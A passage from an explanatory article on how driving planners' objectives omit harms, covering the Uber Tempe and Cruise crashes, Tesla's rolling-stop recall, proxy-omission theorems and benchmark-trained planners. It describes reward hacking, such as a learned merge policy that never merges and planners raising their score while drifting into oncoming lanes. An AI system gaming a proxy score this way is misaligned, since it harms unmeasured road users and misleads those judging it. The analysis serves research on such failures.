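The forecast in Uber's Tempe test car similarly left out an unlikely event. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software did not treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked somebody steadily as a pedestrian. Its classification of the woman kept changing, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Yet operators routinely met pedestrians who crossed this way, and Uber trained them to expect it.

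The software also limited what the car could do in an emergency. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a *jerk* (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Some driving benchmarks put similar limits on braking and jerk in a pass-or-fail comfort score. An emergency triggered the one-second delay in braking, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during this second, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

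If the hazard was still there after one second, the software checked whether the car could avoid the collision within the two limits. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually.

These rules could make the car brake less when it needed to brake harder. The car could brake immediately if a hazard required braking at 6.9 metres per second squared with an acceptable jerk, but it waited one second if the hazard required 7.1. By then the car was closer and would usually need to brake even harder, so the likely response was the gradual slowdown.

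### The last 1.2 seconds

In Tempe, the software planned to steer to the right around the woman 1.5 seconds before the impact. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, or 19.3 metres per second, and the speeds in the NTSB's timeline put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. To stop within a distance $d$ from a speed $v$, a car must brake at

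$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

This gives a required deceleration of 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above Uber's limit of 7 but below the 9.0 that the Tempe police measured as the car's average braking capacity on that road. One second later, the car was about 3.6 metres away and would have needed about 46, which no road car can achieve. Without the delay, the brakes might just have prevented the collision.

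The table shows roughly how fast the car would have hit her under different rules. All the speeds except the recorded one are calculated from the same timeline. The calculations leave out the time brakes take to respond and assume she would still have been at the point of impact.

| Braking rule from 1.2 seconds before the impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Uber's rules (what happened) | 63 km/h |
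| One-second delay, then 7 m/s² at once | 60 km/h |
| No delay, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
| No delay, jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h |
| No delay, 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h |

Changing only one of the rules would have made little difference. If Uber had allowed hard braking to reduce severity but kept the delay, the car would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake. If it had removed the delay but kept the jerk limit, the braking would have built up too slowly, because reaching 7 metres per second squared under that limit takes 1.4 seconds. Without the delay or the jerk limit, the car would have hit her at less than half the speed it did. On the invented harm curve used earlier, that reduces the probability of serious injury from more than half to about 4%, if her change of velocity was close to the car's speed at impact.

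### The false-alarm problem

The false alarms that Uber gave as its reason for the delay were a real concern. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link these crashes to false alarms, but a car that often brakes hard for no visible reason is likely to be rear-ended more often.

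The strength of the braking is a poor guide to whether an alarm is false. What matters is the probability $q$ that the hazard is real, the harm $B$ that immediate braking would prevent if it is, and the harm $F$ that the braking would cause if it isn't. Braking at once does less expected harm than not braking if

$$q\,B > (1 - q)\,F$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that braking prevents a harm of 0.5 when the hazard is real and causes a harm of 0.001 when it is not. The car should then brake even if only one alarm in 400 is real. Waiting for better evidence can still be worthwhile if the delay adds little risk. In Tempe it added a great deal, and the software could have started to brake while it checked.

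The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a planned action may be reasonable in a system under development. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, which removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, allowed emergency braking to reduce a crash's severity, and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was by then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, whereas its cars in Tempe had driven at up to 72 km/h. The result therefore does not show that the original concern about false alarms was unfounded.

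### Other causes of the Tempe crash

The braking rules were only one part of what went wrong. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

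Uber relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency, but the software sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB attributed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against inattention to a weak safety culture. It said the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

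Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 variations, the car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic, but they support the view that prompt braking could have saved her even this late.

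Better perception and prediction would have been enough to prevent the Tempe crash. When Uber simulated it with its September 2018 software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, so the emergency limits would never have applied. The crash was therefore not purely a case of objective misspecification, but this is only a partial defence of the limits, because an emergency rule has to work when another part of the system has already failed.

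### Tesla's rolling stops

Uber's limits kept a car from braking, while the thresholds in Tesla's "rolling stop" feature determined when a car could skip a legally required stop. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that needs a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which covers 53,822 vehicles, lists seven conditions under which a car could pass through an all-way-stop intersection without stopping.

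The driver had to switch the feature on, and the car had to approach such an intersection at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). All roads entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car needed sufficient visibility. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

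Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" with the feature (Claims Journal, 2022). The danger at an empty intersection is indeed very small, because a car travelling at 9 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops within half a metre. But if the car fails to detect a cyclist, the software treats the intersection as empty and the car rolls through. A rule that always requires a full stop applies even when the car misses the cyclist, and it gives them both more time to detect each other.

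In its filing, Tesla acknowledged that entering the intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, but said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. The lack of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, because a small increase in risk could easily have gone unnoticed. The feature had been in use for 15 months in a limited early-access programme, and the filing does not give the number of intersections at which cars used it.

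The recall is therefore much weaker evidence of dangerous driving than the Tempe crash, but it more clearly shows a mismatch between a designer's objective and the public's, because the cars did what Tesla intended. *Tesla Recalls 54000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, published by The Drive, reports that most US states require a full stop at a stop sign, whatever the car's speed. Tesla had replaced that requirement with its own thresholds. It decided on the recall on 20 January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA that month, and disabled the feature through a software update.

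## How a planner avoids a counted harm by causing an uncounted one

Weights and thresholds can only limit a harm that the score includes. The planner can cause any amount of a harm the score omits without penalty, and it will cause that harm whenever doing so improves something the score counts.

Suppose a cyclist ahead of the car begins to wobble while a motorcyclist follows close behind the car. The car can brake gently or hard, and its harm score counts only the risks to people in front of it.

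| Braking | Risk to cyclist | Risk to motorcyclist | Cost counting only the cyclist | Cost counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Hard | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.024 |

The planner brakes hard, which lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.001 and raises the motorcyclist's by 0.014. Because its harm score omits the motorcyclist's risk, it would make the same choice even if a serious injury to the motorcyclist were certain. Giving that risk a weight of only 0.1 would reverse the decision, since gentle braking would then have a harm score of 0.0101 and hard braking 0.0105. Even a weight that is too low limits how much harm the planner will accept for a small gain.

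Leaving a harm out of the score does no damage as long as causing that harm doesn't improve the score. For instance, if the score ignored the direction of travel, the car might still keep to its own lane on an empty road, but it would use the oncoming lane whenever that saved time.

A score can also omit a harm that it seems to cover. Mosaic's collision factor counts only at-fault collisions. Under traffic rules, the driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end crash, so hard braking that causes one may not change such a factor. Similarly, if harm is measured against a default of "doing nothing", failing to brake counts as harmless.

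### The omission theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when a machine keeps improving a score that leaves something out. They describe the world by $L$ quantities that people value, $s_1$ to $s_L$. The *true utility* $U$ rises with every quantity. They represent limited resources by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every quantity. Once the resources are used up, a gain in one quantity requires a loss in another. Each quantity has a lowest possible value. The machine maximises a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true utility, which rises with some of the quantities and ignores at least one.

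The first result is that if the machine's changes settle on a final state, every omitted quantity is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted quantity slightly and use the freed resources to raise a quantity in the proxy. That would improve the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two quantities, happiness and beauty. The same numbers can stand for the safety of people ahead of a car, $x$, and of people behind it, $y$. The true utility is $x + y$, neither quantity can fall below zero, and the constraint is

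$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The planner's score counts only $x$. If it starts at $x = y = 3$, optimisation could proceed like this:

| Stage | $x$ (ahead) | $y$ (behind) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources go to $x$ | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| $y$ falls to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| $y$ falls to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| $y$ falls to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The score improves at every stage, and at first people benefit too, because some resources were unused. After that, the people ahead gain only when those behind lose, and they gain less for each additional unit lost. Giving up the last unit of $y$ raises $x$ by only 0.08. True utility peaks at 6.64, when $x = y = 3.32$, but nothing makes the planner stop near that point.

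Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever quantities the proxy includes. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must be closed and bounded for every $u$.) The second is that an omitted quantity can fall low enough.

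### How far the theorem applies to driving

Neth points out that the second condition may not hold. If the example starts at $x = y = 2$, the true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 under full optimisation, because $y$ cannot fall below zero. The first condition is also too strict, since it rules out any utility with a worst possible value. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm scale ends at 1, so a utility built from it for a fixed number of people would have a worst possible value.

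Neth therefore proposes a weaker condition with two parts. Some omitted quantity must start above its minimum, and every possible state with that quantity at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy then always leaves people worse off than before. The example meets this condition at $x = y = 3$, because the best state with $y = 0$ scores only 4.25. The condition is also plausible on a road, where hardly anybody would give up all the safety of the people behind for a little more safety ahead.

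All these results describe what happens when the machine optimises as far as it can, but they don't show how quickly the harm appears. A planner that compares 15 trajectories only picks the best of those 15, which may do little harm to the people behind it. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers also questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include one that sacrifices an omitted quantity for a small gain in the score, so a more thorough search can make the driving worse.

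Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the machine keeps every omitted quantity at its starting value, an improvement in a suitable proxy is also an improvement in true utility. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy as the situation changes. Neth objects that both methods require measuring the omitted quantities, and people used a proxy because those quantities were hard to measure. The objection is weaker for the motorcyclist, whom rear-facing sensors can detect, than for a harm nobody has thought of. Companies that revise their software after a crash are in effect changing the proxy, but the change may come only after somebody has been hurt.

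### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners do more damage when the reward is flawed. They trained policies on proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment, then evaluated each policy by a separate "true" reward. Of the nine proxies they wrote, some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, others used the wrong concept for what mattered, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

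| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too low a penalty for acceleration | weight | no | no |
| Traffic | Too low a penalty for lane changes | weight | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | Too low a penalty for harm to health | weight | no | no |
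| Pandemic | Political cost left out | concept | yes | yes |
| Game | Too little weight on smooth movement | weight | no | no |
| Game | Added penalty for shooting | concept | no | no |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of the patient's costs | concept | yes | no |

Pan and colleagues made the policies more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of these five, the reward dropped suddenly because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour once the network passed a certain size. These sudden drops were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

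The pandemic policy is the clearest case of an omission, because its proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it restricted people when there were few visible signs of infection, which could cause public unrest that the proxy did not count.

Wrong weights lowered the true reward in one of four cases, and wrong concepts or scope lowered it in four of five. This fits the idea that leaving something out is more dangerous than undervaluing it, but nine cases, all designed by the researchers, are too few to establish it. The classification is also uncertain. Pan and colleagues' summary lists putting too little weight on smooth movement in the game as harmless, but the true reward eventually fell when they trained the policy for longer. The insulin case depends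 on treating low cost as what the patient really wants. The larger networks used more insulin but reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and many patients would gladly pay for that reduction.

In most of the cases, the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even after training, but this did not reliably prevent the true reward from falling. The experiments used small networks and simple simulators, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They show that greater capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, but not how often this happens in a modern driving system.

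### The motorway merge

In one of the traffic simulations, a learned policy controls the acceleration of cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The other cars follow a standard formula for human driving. The designers want short travel times, but the proxy rewards high average speed across all cars.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 cars are travelling along the motorway at 30 metres per second and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, the others have to make room, and all 21 cars travel at 27. If it stops on the ramp, the motorway cars stay at 30 and the average is

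$$\frac{20 \times 30 + 1 \times 0}{21} \approx 28.6$$

Stopping therefore earns the higher reward, both now and at every later moment, so the car never merges. On a three-kilometre stretch, the motorway cars each save 11 seconds. Once the ramp car's journey has lasted more than about five and a half minutes, the average travel time of the 21 cars is longer than if the ramp car had merged, and it keeps rising.

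A stationary car adds a speed of zero to the average however long it has waited, whereas its travel time keeps growing. A policy rewarded for average speed can therefore leave the ramp car waiting indefinitely and lose only a limited amount of reward, which the far more numerous motorway cars more than make up for.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, smaller networks learned to merge and slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop. The researchers also tried to detect such policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small network they trusted. For this proxy, the best reported detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best detectors in the other four tests scored between 75% and 89%.

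An ordinary planner is unlikely to strand its own car on a ramp, because its score normally rewards that car's progress. It is more likely to merge too aggressively. If the score omits delay to other drivers, the planner scores better when the car pushes into a small gap and makes the motorway traffic brake.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis, both part of an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

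The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. The first car to hit her there was a Nissan, whose human driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
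| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops and, a twentieth of a second later, starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a fallback mode that slows the car gradually |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

According to the technical analysis, the car could have avoided hitting her if it had started to brake when she entered its lane. The dragging resulted from what the software did after the impact, and two separate faults contributed to it.

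The collision detection software classified the crash as a side impact, although the front bumper hit the pedestrian first. The software relied on tracking information from just before the crash, when the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar. A camera on the left side showed her lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

The other fault was the rule that followed from this classification. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact. The redacted investigation report gives no reason for this beyond reaching a "minimal risk condition", which, despite its name, means only a stable stopped condition. The car had already stopped, so it left one stationary position for another that was out of traffic.

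Clearing the lane reduces the risk that another vehicle will hit the stationary car, but the rule let the car move without first ruling out a person underneath. Suppose, using invented figures, that driving with somebody trapped causes a harm of 0.5, and that waiting in the lane a few more seconds causes an expected harm of 0.0001. Waiting is then better if the chance that somebody is trapped is above 1 in 5,000. That chance must have been far higher here, because the car had just had a collision after losing track of a pedestrian. Even a correctly classified side impact would not justify moving at once, since a cyclist who hits the side of a car can fall under its wheels.

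Waiting could also have given a person time to judge whether the car should move. Koopman reports that Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over. He argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move. Even according to the technical analysis, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

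With perfect perception, the car would presumably have recognised a frontal collision and stayed where it was, so by that test the dragging was primarily a perception fault. But the wrong classification led to a second injury because of the rule, under which the car could have continued for up to 30 metres. It stopped earlier only because the software detected wheel slip, without recognising the cause. The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, so the parts apparently worked as Cruise designed them.

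The recall filings put more emphasis on the classification. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, lists the collision detection subsystem as the affected component. According to NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as a possible attempt to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This describes the unwanted result without identifying whether the classification or the rule caused it, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 23E-086 gives no cause either.

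Cruise had a motive for keeping lanes clear, because its cars had repeatedly obstructed traffic and emergency services, which had caused tension with the city. This may have influenced the rule, but Koopman does not make that connection. He criticises the company's conduct after the crash, including its failure to volunteer that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders, cut its workforce by 24% and shut down its public robotaxi service for an extended period.

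### Other recalls

In August 2024, Cruise recalled software in 1,194 vehicles because of a problem much like the one in the opening example of the motorcyclist. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a summary of the recall, the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Braking then shortens the gap and makes a rear-end collision more likely.

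The summary does not give a cause. A score that ignored traffic behind the car could assign little harm to unexpected braking, but it would not explain why an approaching vehicle triggered the braking. A false prediction that the cyclist was about to cut in front, for example, could explain that trigger even if the score was sound.

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is closer to an example of displaced harm. Waymo named two possible causes, one of which was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If that was the cause, the cars avoided one danger by driving into an area where they could have endangered road workers or hit equipment.

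### Evasive swerves

A swerve can avoid one collision by moving the car into somebody else's path. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated this kind of manoeuvre at a T-junction where a truck blocks the road. They compared a car that could only brake with one that could also steer around the truck. The main comparison covered 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road, with speeds from 30 to 72 km/h.

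Braking alone avoided the truck in 45% of these cases and steering in 81%. The average remaining impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9. Arab and colleagues calculate from this that impact energy fell by about 75%, but they seem to have squared the average speeds instead of averaging the squared speeds. If steering mainly eliminates the slower crashes and leaves the faster ones, the true reduction is smaller.

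The comparison may also underrate braking. By their own formula, a car travelling at speed $v$ can stop in time if the time to collision is at least

$$\frac{v}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction of the road surface and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 57 km/h and a friction of 1.0, this is 0.81 seconds. Yet in the simulations, braking never avoided the truck above about 56 km/h, although the tests at those speeds included longer warnings than the formula requires. Unless the simulated brakes were slow to respond, steering should have had a smaller advantage.

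The simulations varied the car's speed, the time to collision, the friction and the width of the gap, but they included no oncoming or following traffic. In their hazard analysis, Arab and colleagues note that an unnecessary swerve may cause a rear-end collision or loss of control, a late one may bring the car into conflict with oncoming traffic, and one that lasts too long may leave it in an unsafe lane. The reported success rate counts none of these outcomes, so tuning a planner to raise that rate would not lead it to check the opposite lane before swerving.

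How much this matters depends on how busy the road is. Out of 100 cases like those simulated, braking leaves 55 collisions with the truck, while steering leaves 19. Suppose hitting an oncoming car does five times as much harm as hitting the truck, because the two vehicles' speeds add up. If the car steers every time, steering loses its advantage once 9% of the 81 swerves that avoid the truck end in a collision with an oncoming car. If it steers only in the 36 cases where braking would fail and steering would succeed, this break-even rate rises to 20%. The swerve is clearly better on an empty road, but on a busy two-lane street either rate could be easy to exceed.

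## What happens when planners are trained on a driving benchmark's score

Arab and colleagues used their success rate only to report results, but many researchers now also train a planner on the score they later use to judge it. A common choice is the *PDM Score* (Predictive Driver Model Score) of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner receives the sensor data from one moment of a drive and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. Software then simulates a car following that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does.

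### The PDM Score

The score has two gates and a weighted average:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road. Progress (EP) compares the distance covered with that of a rule-based reference planner and reaches 1 if the car gets at least as far. Time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C) are tests that a trajectory passes or fails. With invented results for the cyclist example, the scores are:

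| Trajectory | Gates | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overtake with plenty of room | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Overtake, too close to the oncoming car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Overtake and hit the cyclist | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

This order is sensible. The third trajectory, for instance, scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58, so a planner with an accurate forecast would stay behind.

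*VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human drivers in the recordings score 0.948 on average in NAVSIM's standard test. They get full marks for both gates and for time to collision, almost full marks for comfort, and 0.875 for progress. Progress therefore accounts for almost all the points they lose, so a planner can beat them only by getting further in four seconds.

Xing and colleagues' own planner, Vault, scored 0.946, with a progress of 0.929. During training, it learns from human drivers and from those of its own trajectories that earned a perfect score. In two of the six test scenes that Xing and colleagues illustrate, Vault overtakes on the right where the human kept following the vehicle ahead. Vault did slightly better on collisions and time to collision than a version that learned only from humans.

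A third version learned from one perfect-scoring trajectory per scene instead of the human one. Its progress was the highest of the three, at 0.930, but its collision subscore was 0.983, below the 0.987 of the version that learned only from humans. None of the trajectories it learned from had caused a collision. Presumably a trajectory that goes as far as possible leaves little room for error, so an imperfect copy is more likely to hit something.

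### The extended score

The second version of NAVSIM uses an *extended* score:

$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5(\text{EP} + \text{TTC}) + 2(\text{LK} + \text{HC} + \text{EC})}{16}$$

The new gates check the direction of travel (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). A trajectory fails lane keeping (LK) if it stays more than half a metre from the centreline for two seconds outside an intersection. History comfort (HC) applies the comfort limits to the planned motion together with the car's motion just before it. Extended comfort (EC) requires two successive plans to produce similar motion.

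The extended score also excuses a planner's violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same kind of violation in that scene. This makes sense when, for example, the only way past a parked van is across the centreline. But the rule, as Xing and colleagues describe it, depends only on whether the human committed the violation, so it would also excuse a planner that stayed in the oncoming lane long after passing the van.

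Scores depend heavily on how the software applies this rule. A correction to the software raised Vault's score from 0.883 to 0.912 and the human drivers' from 0.903 to 0.945, with no change in the driving. Both increases are larger than the 0.009 separating the next three planners in Xing and colleagues' comparison.

### Wrong-way driving at no cost

The original PDM Score has no penalty for driving against traffic. NAVSIM's software checks the direction of travel but gives the result a weight of zero, so direction is a missing attribute under Knox and colleagues' checks. To measure what this allows, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, took trajectories that follow the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speeds, which put some of them in an oncoming lane.

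They then selected 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which the original and shifted trajectories both passed the two gates, made almost the same progress, and had identical results for time to collision and comfort. The shifted trajectories covered an average of 8.80 metres in the wrong direction, yet the average difference in score was about 0.00002. If direction had been a gate, as it is in the extended score, the shifted trajectories would have scored 0.797 lower on average.

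Because Zhu and colleagues matched everything that the score counts, the pairs were almost certain to score the same. The experiment confirms that the gap exists but not that planners exploit it. Better evidence that they do comes from TOAD, a method that refines a planner's trajectory by searching variations of it for a higher predicted score. On a set of difficult scenes, one round of search raised the top-ranked candidate's PDM Score by 0.008, while its direction subscore fell from 0.94 to 0.91.

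TOAD's search includes penalties for discomfort and for straying from the original proposal, so the trajectory it selects can differ from the top-ranked candidate. After ten rounds, the selected trajectory had a direction subscore of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the top-ranked one. When Zhu and colleagues ran a later version of TOAD with direction in its objective, the search improved the direction subscore very slightly. This suggests that adding the missing term helped, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

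### Differences within the comfort limits

Comfort counts towards the PDM Score, but nearly every trajectory passes. Zhu and colleagues checked 24 planner configurations on the standard test, and 410 of the 291,504 results (0.14%) failed on comfort. Comfort makes up a sixth of the weighted average, so that sixth is the same for almost every trajectory. One of the six comfort checks, on sideways acceleration, can never fail because the simulated car's motion model sets that value to zero.

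As a result, very different plans can tie for first place. The planner DiffusionDriveV2 chooses from 800 candidates. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, more than one candidate tied for the highest score, about 147 on average. Zhu and colleagues compared the tied plans by *heading jitter*, which adds up how much the car's turning changes from one half-second to the next. It ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians (about 25° to 418°). At the low end, the car drives fairly smoothly, while at the high end it swings repeatedly from side to side.

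Such differences do not always matter, since a limit is meant to separate acceptable motion from unacceptable. On another benchmark, nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the planner Plan-R1's average peak jerk along the direction of travel by 18% to 24%. But that average was still only about 1 metre per second cubed, roughly a quarter of NAVSIM's limit.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the pass-or-fail comfort term with three continuous ones and rescored the same trajectories. DiffusionDriveV2 kept 65% to 98% of its lead over its predecessor, so the pass-or-fail term explains at most part of that lead.

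### Before and after training

ReCogDrive (in 2B and 8B sizes), Qwen-Drive and NoRD first learned to imitate human drivers. Their developers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the PDM Score or, for Qwen-Drive, on a variant that also rewards staying close to the human's path. Zhu and colleagues compared each planner before and after this second stage.

| Planner | PDM Score | Extended score | Direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
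|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The PDM Score rose for all four planners. Direction and lane keeping, which the score does not count, got worse for both ReCogDrive planners. ReCogDrive-2B failed lane keeping in 14% of scenes before training and in about 20% afterwards. Qwen-Drive's lane keeping also got slightly worse, but the change in its direction subscore is too small to distinguish from chance.

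NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower score, so it had more to gain from driving better. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may prevent it from planning unnatural motion, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation. NoRD's progress subscore rose because it passed the gates in 92.3% of scenes, up from 81.7%. In the scenes where it passed, its progress hardly changed, and it planned to drive slightly slower than before.

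Training also often made planners better at staying on the road. In the 450 difficult scenes, ReCogDrive-2B stayed on the road 91% of the time after training, up from 83% before. Qwen-Drive improved from 89% to 94% and NoRD from 65% to 84%. Leaving the road is usually more dangerous than drifting half a metre from the centre of a lane, so these improvements may well matter more than the losses in the table.

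The gains were less certain on NAVSIM's harder test, which adds to these scenes 5,462 synthetic ones where the car starts from a position it never had in the recording. NoRD's extended score rose by 0.079, but the changes for both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive were between −0.008 and +0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. Their successive plans also became much less consistent. On the original scenes, they passed extended comfort 76% to 81% of the time before the training and 20% to 34% afterwards.

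The strongest evidence in favour of training on a score comes from Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*. Their planner, ZTRS, learned from the extended score without any human examples, and they left out the rule that excuses human violations. They then tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator in which the planner has to respond to the results of its own driving. ZTRS scored 32.9 out of 100, against 28.2 for a comparable planner that had learned partly from humans. (The text of the article gives ZTRS a lower figure, 28.9.)

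Li and colleagues conclude that ZTRS did not merely learn to "hack" its reward. Its success in a different simulator, HUGSIM, supports this, but HUGSIM's score is not an independent measure. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average of the same kinds of collision, road, time-to-collision and comfort terms, and it does not measure driving direction or lane keeping.

Li and colleagues also had to correct the reward. When trained on the extended score alone, ZTRS passed the extended comfort check in 53.8% of scenes, compared with 80.5% for a version that imitated humans. Subtracting a further penalty for inconsistent plans from the reward raised ZTRS's rate to 77.2%. The extended score already penalizes inconsistency, but evidently too lightly to keep the plans consistent.

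*RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) used a reward similar to the PDM Score more cautiously. It gave the reward a small weight while training a fast planner to copy a slower one, and also kept the fast planner close to human driving. The fast planner's results in nuPlan were comparable to the slower one's, so the reward at least did no obvious damage.

### From the plan to the car's motion

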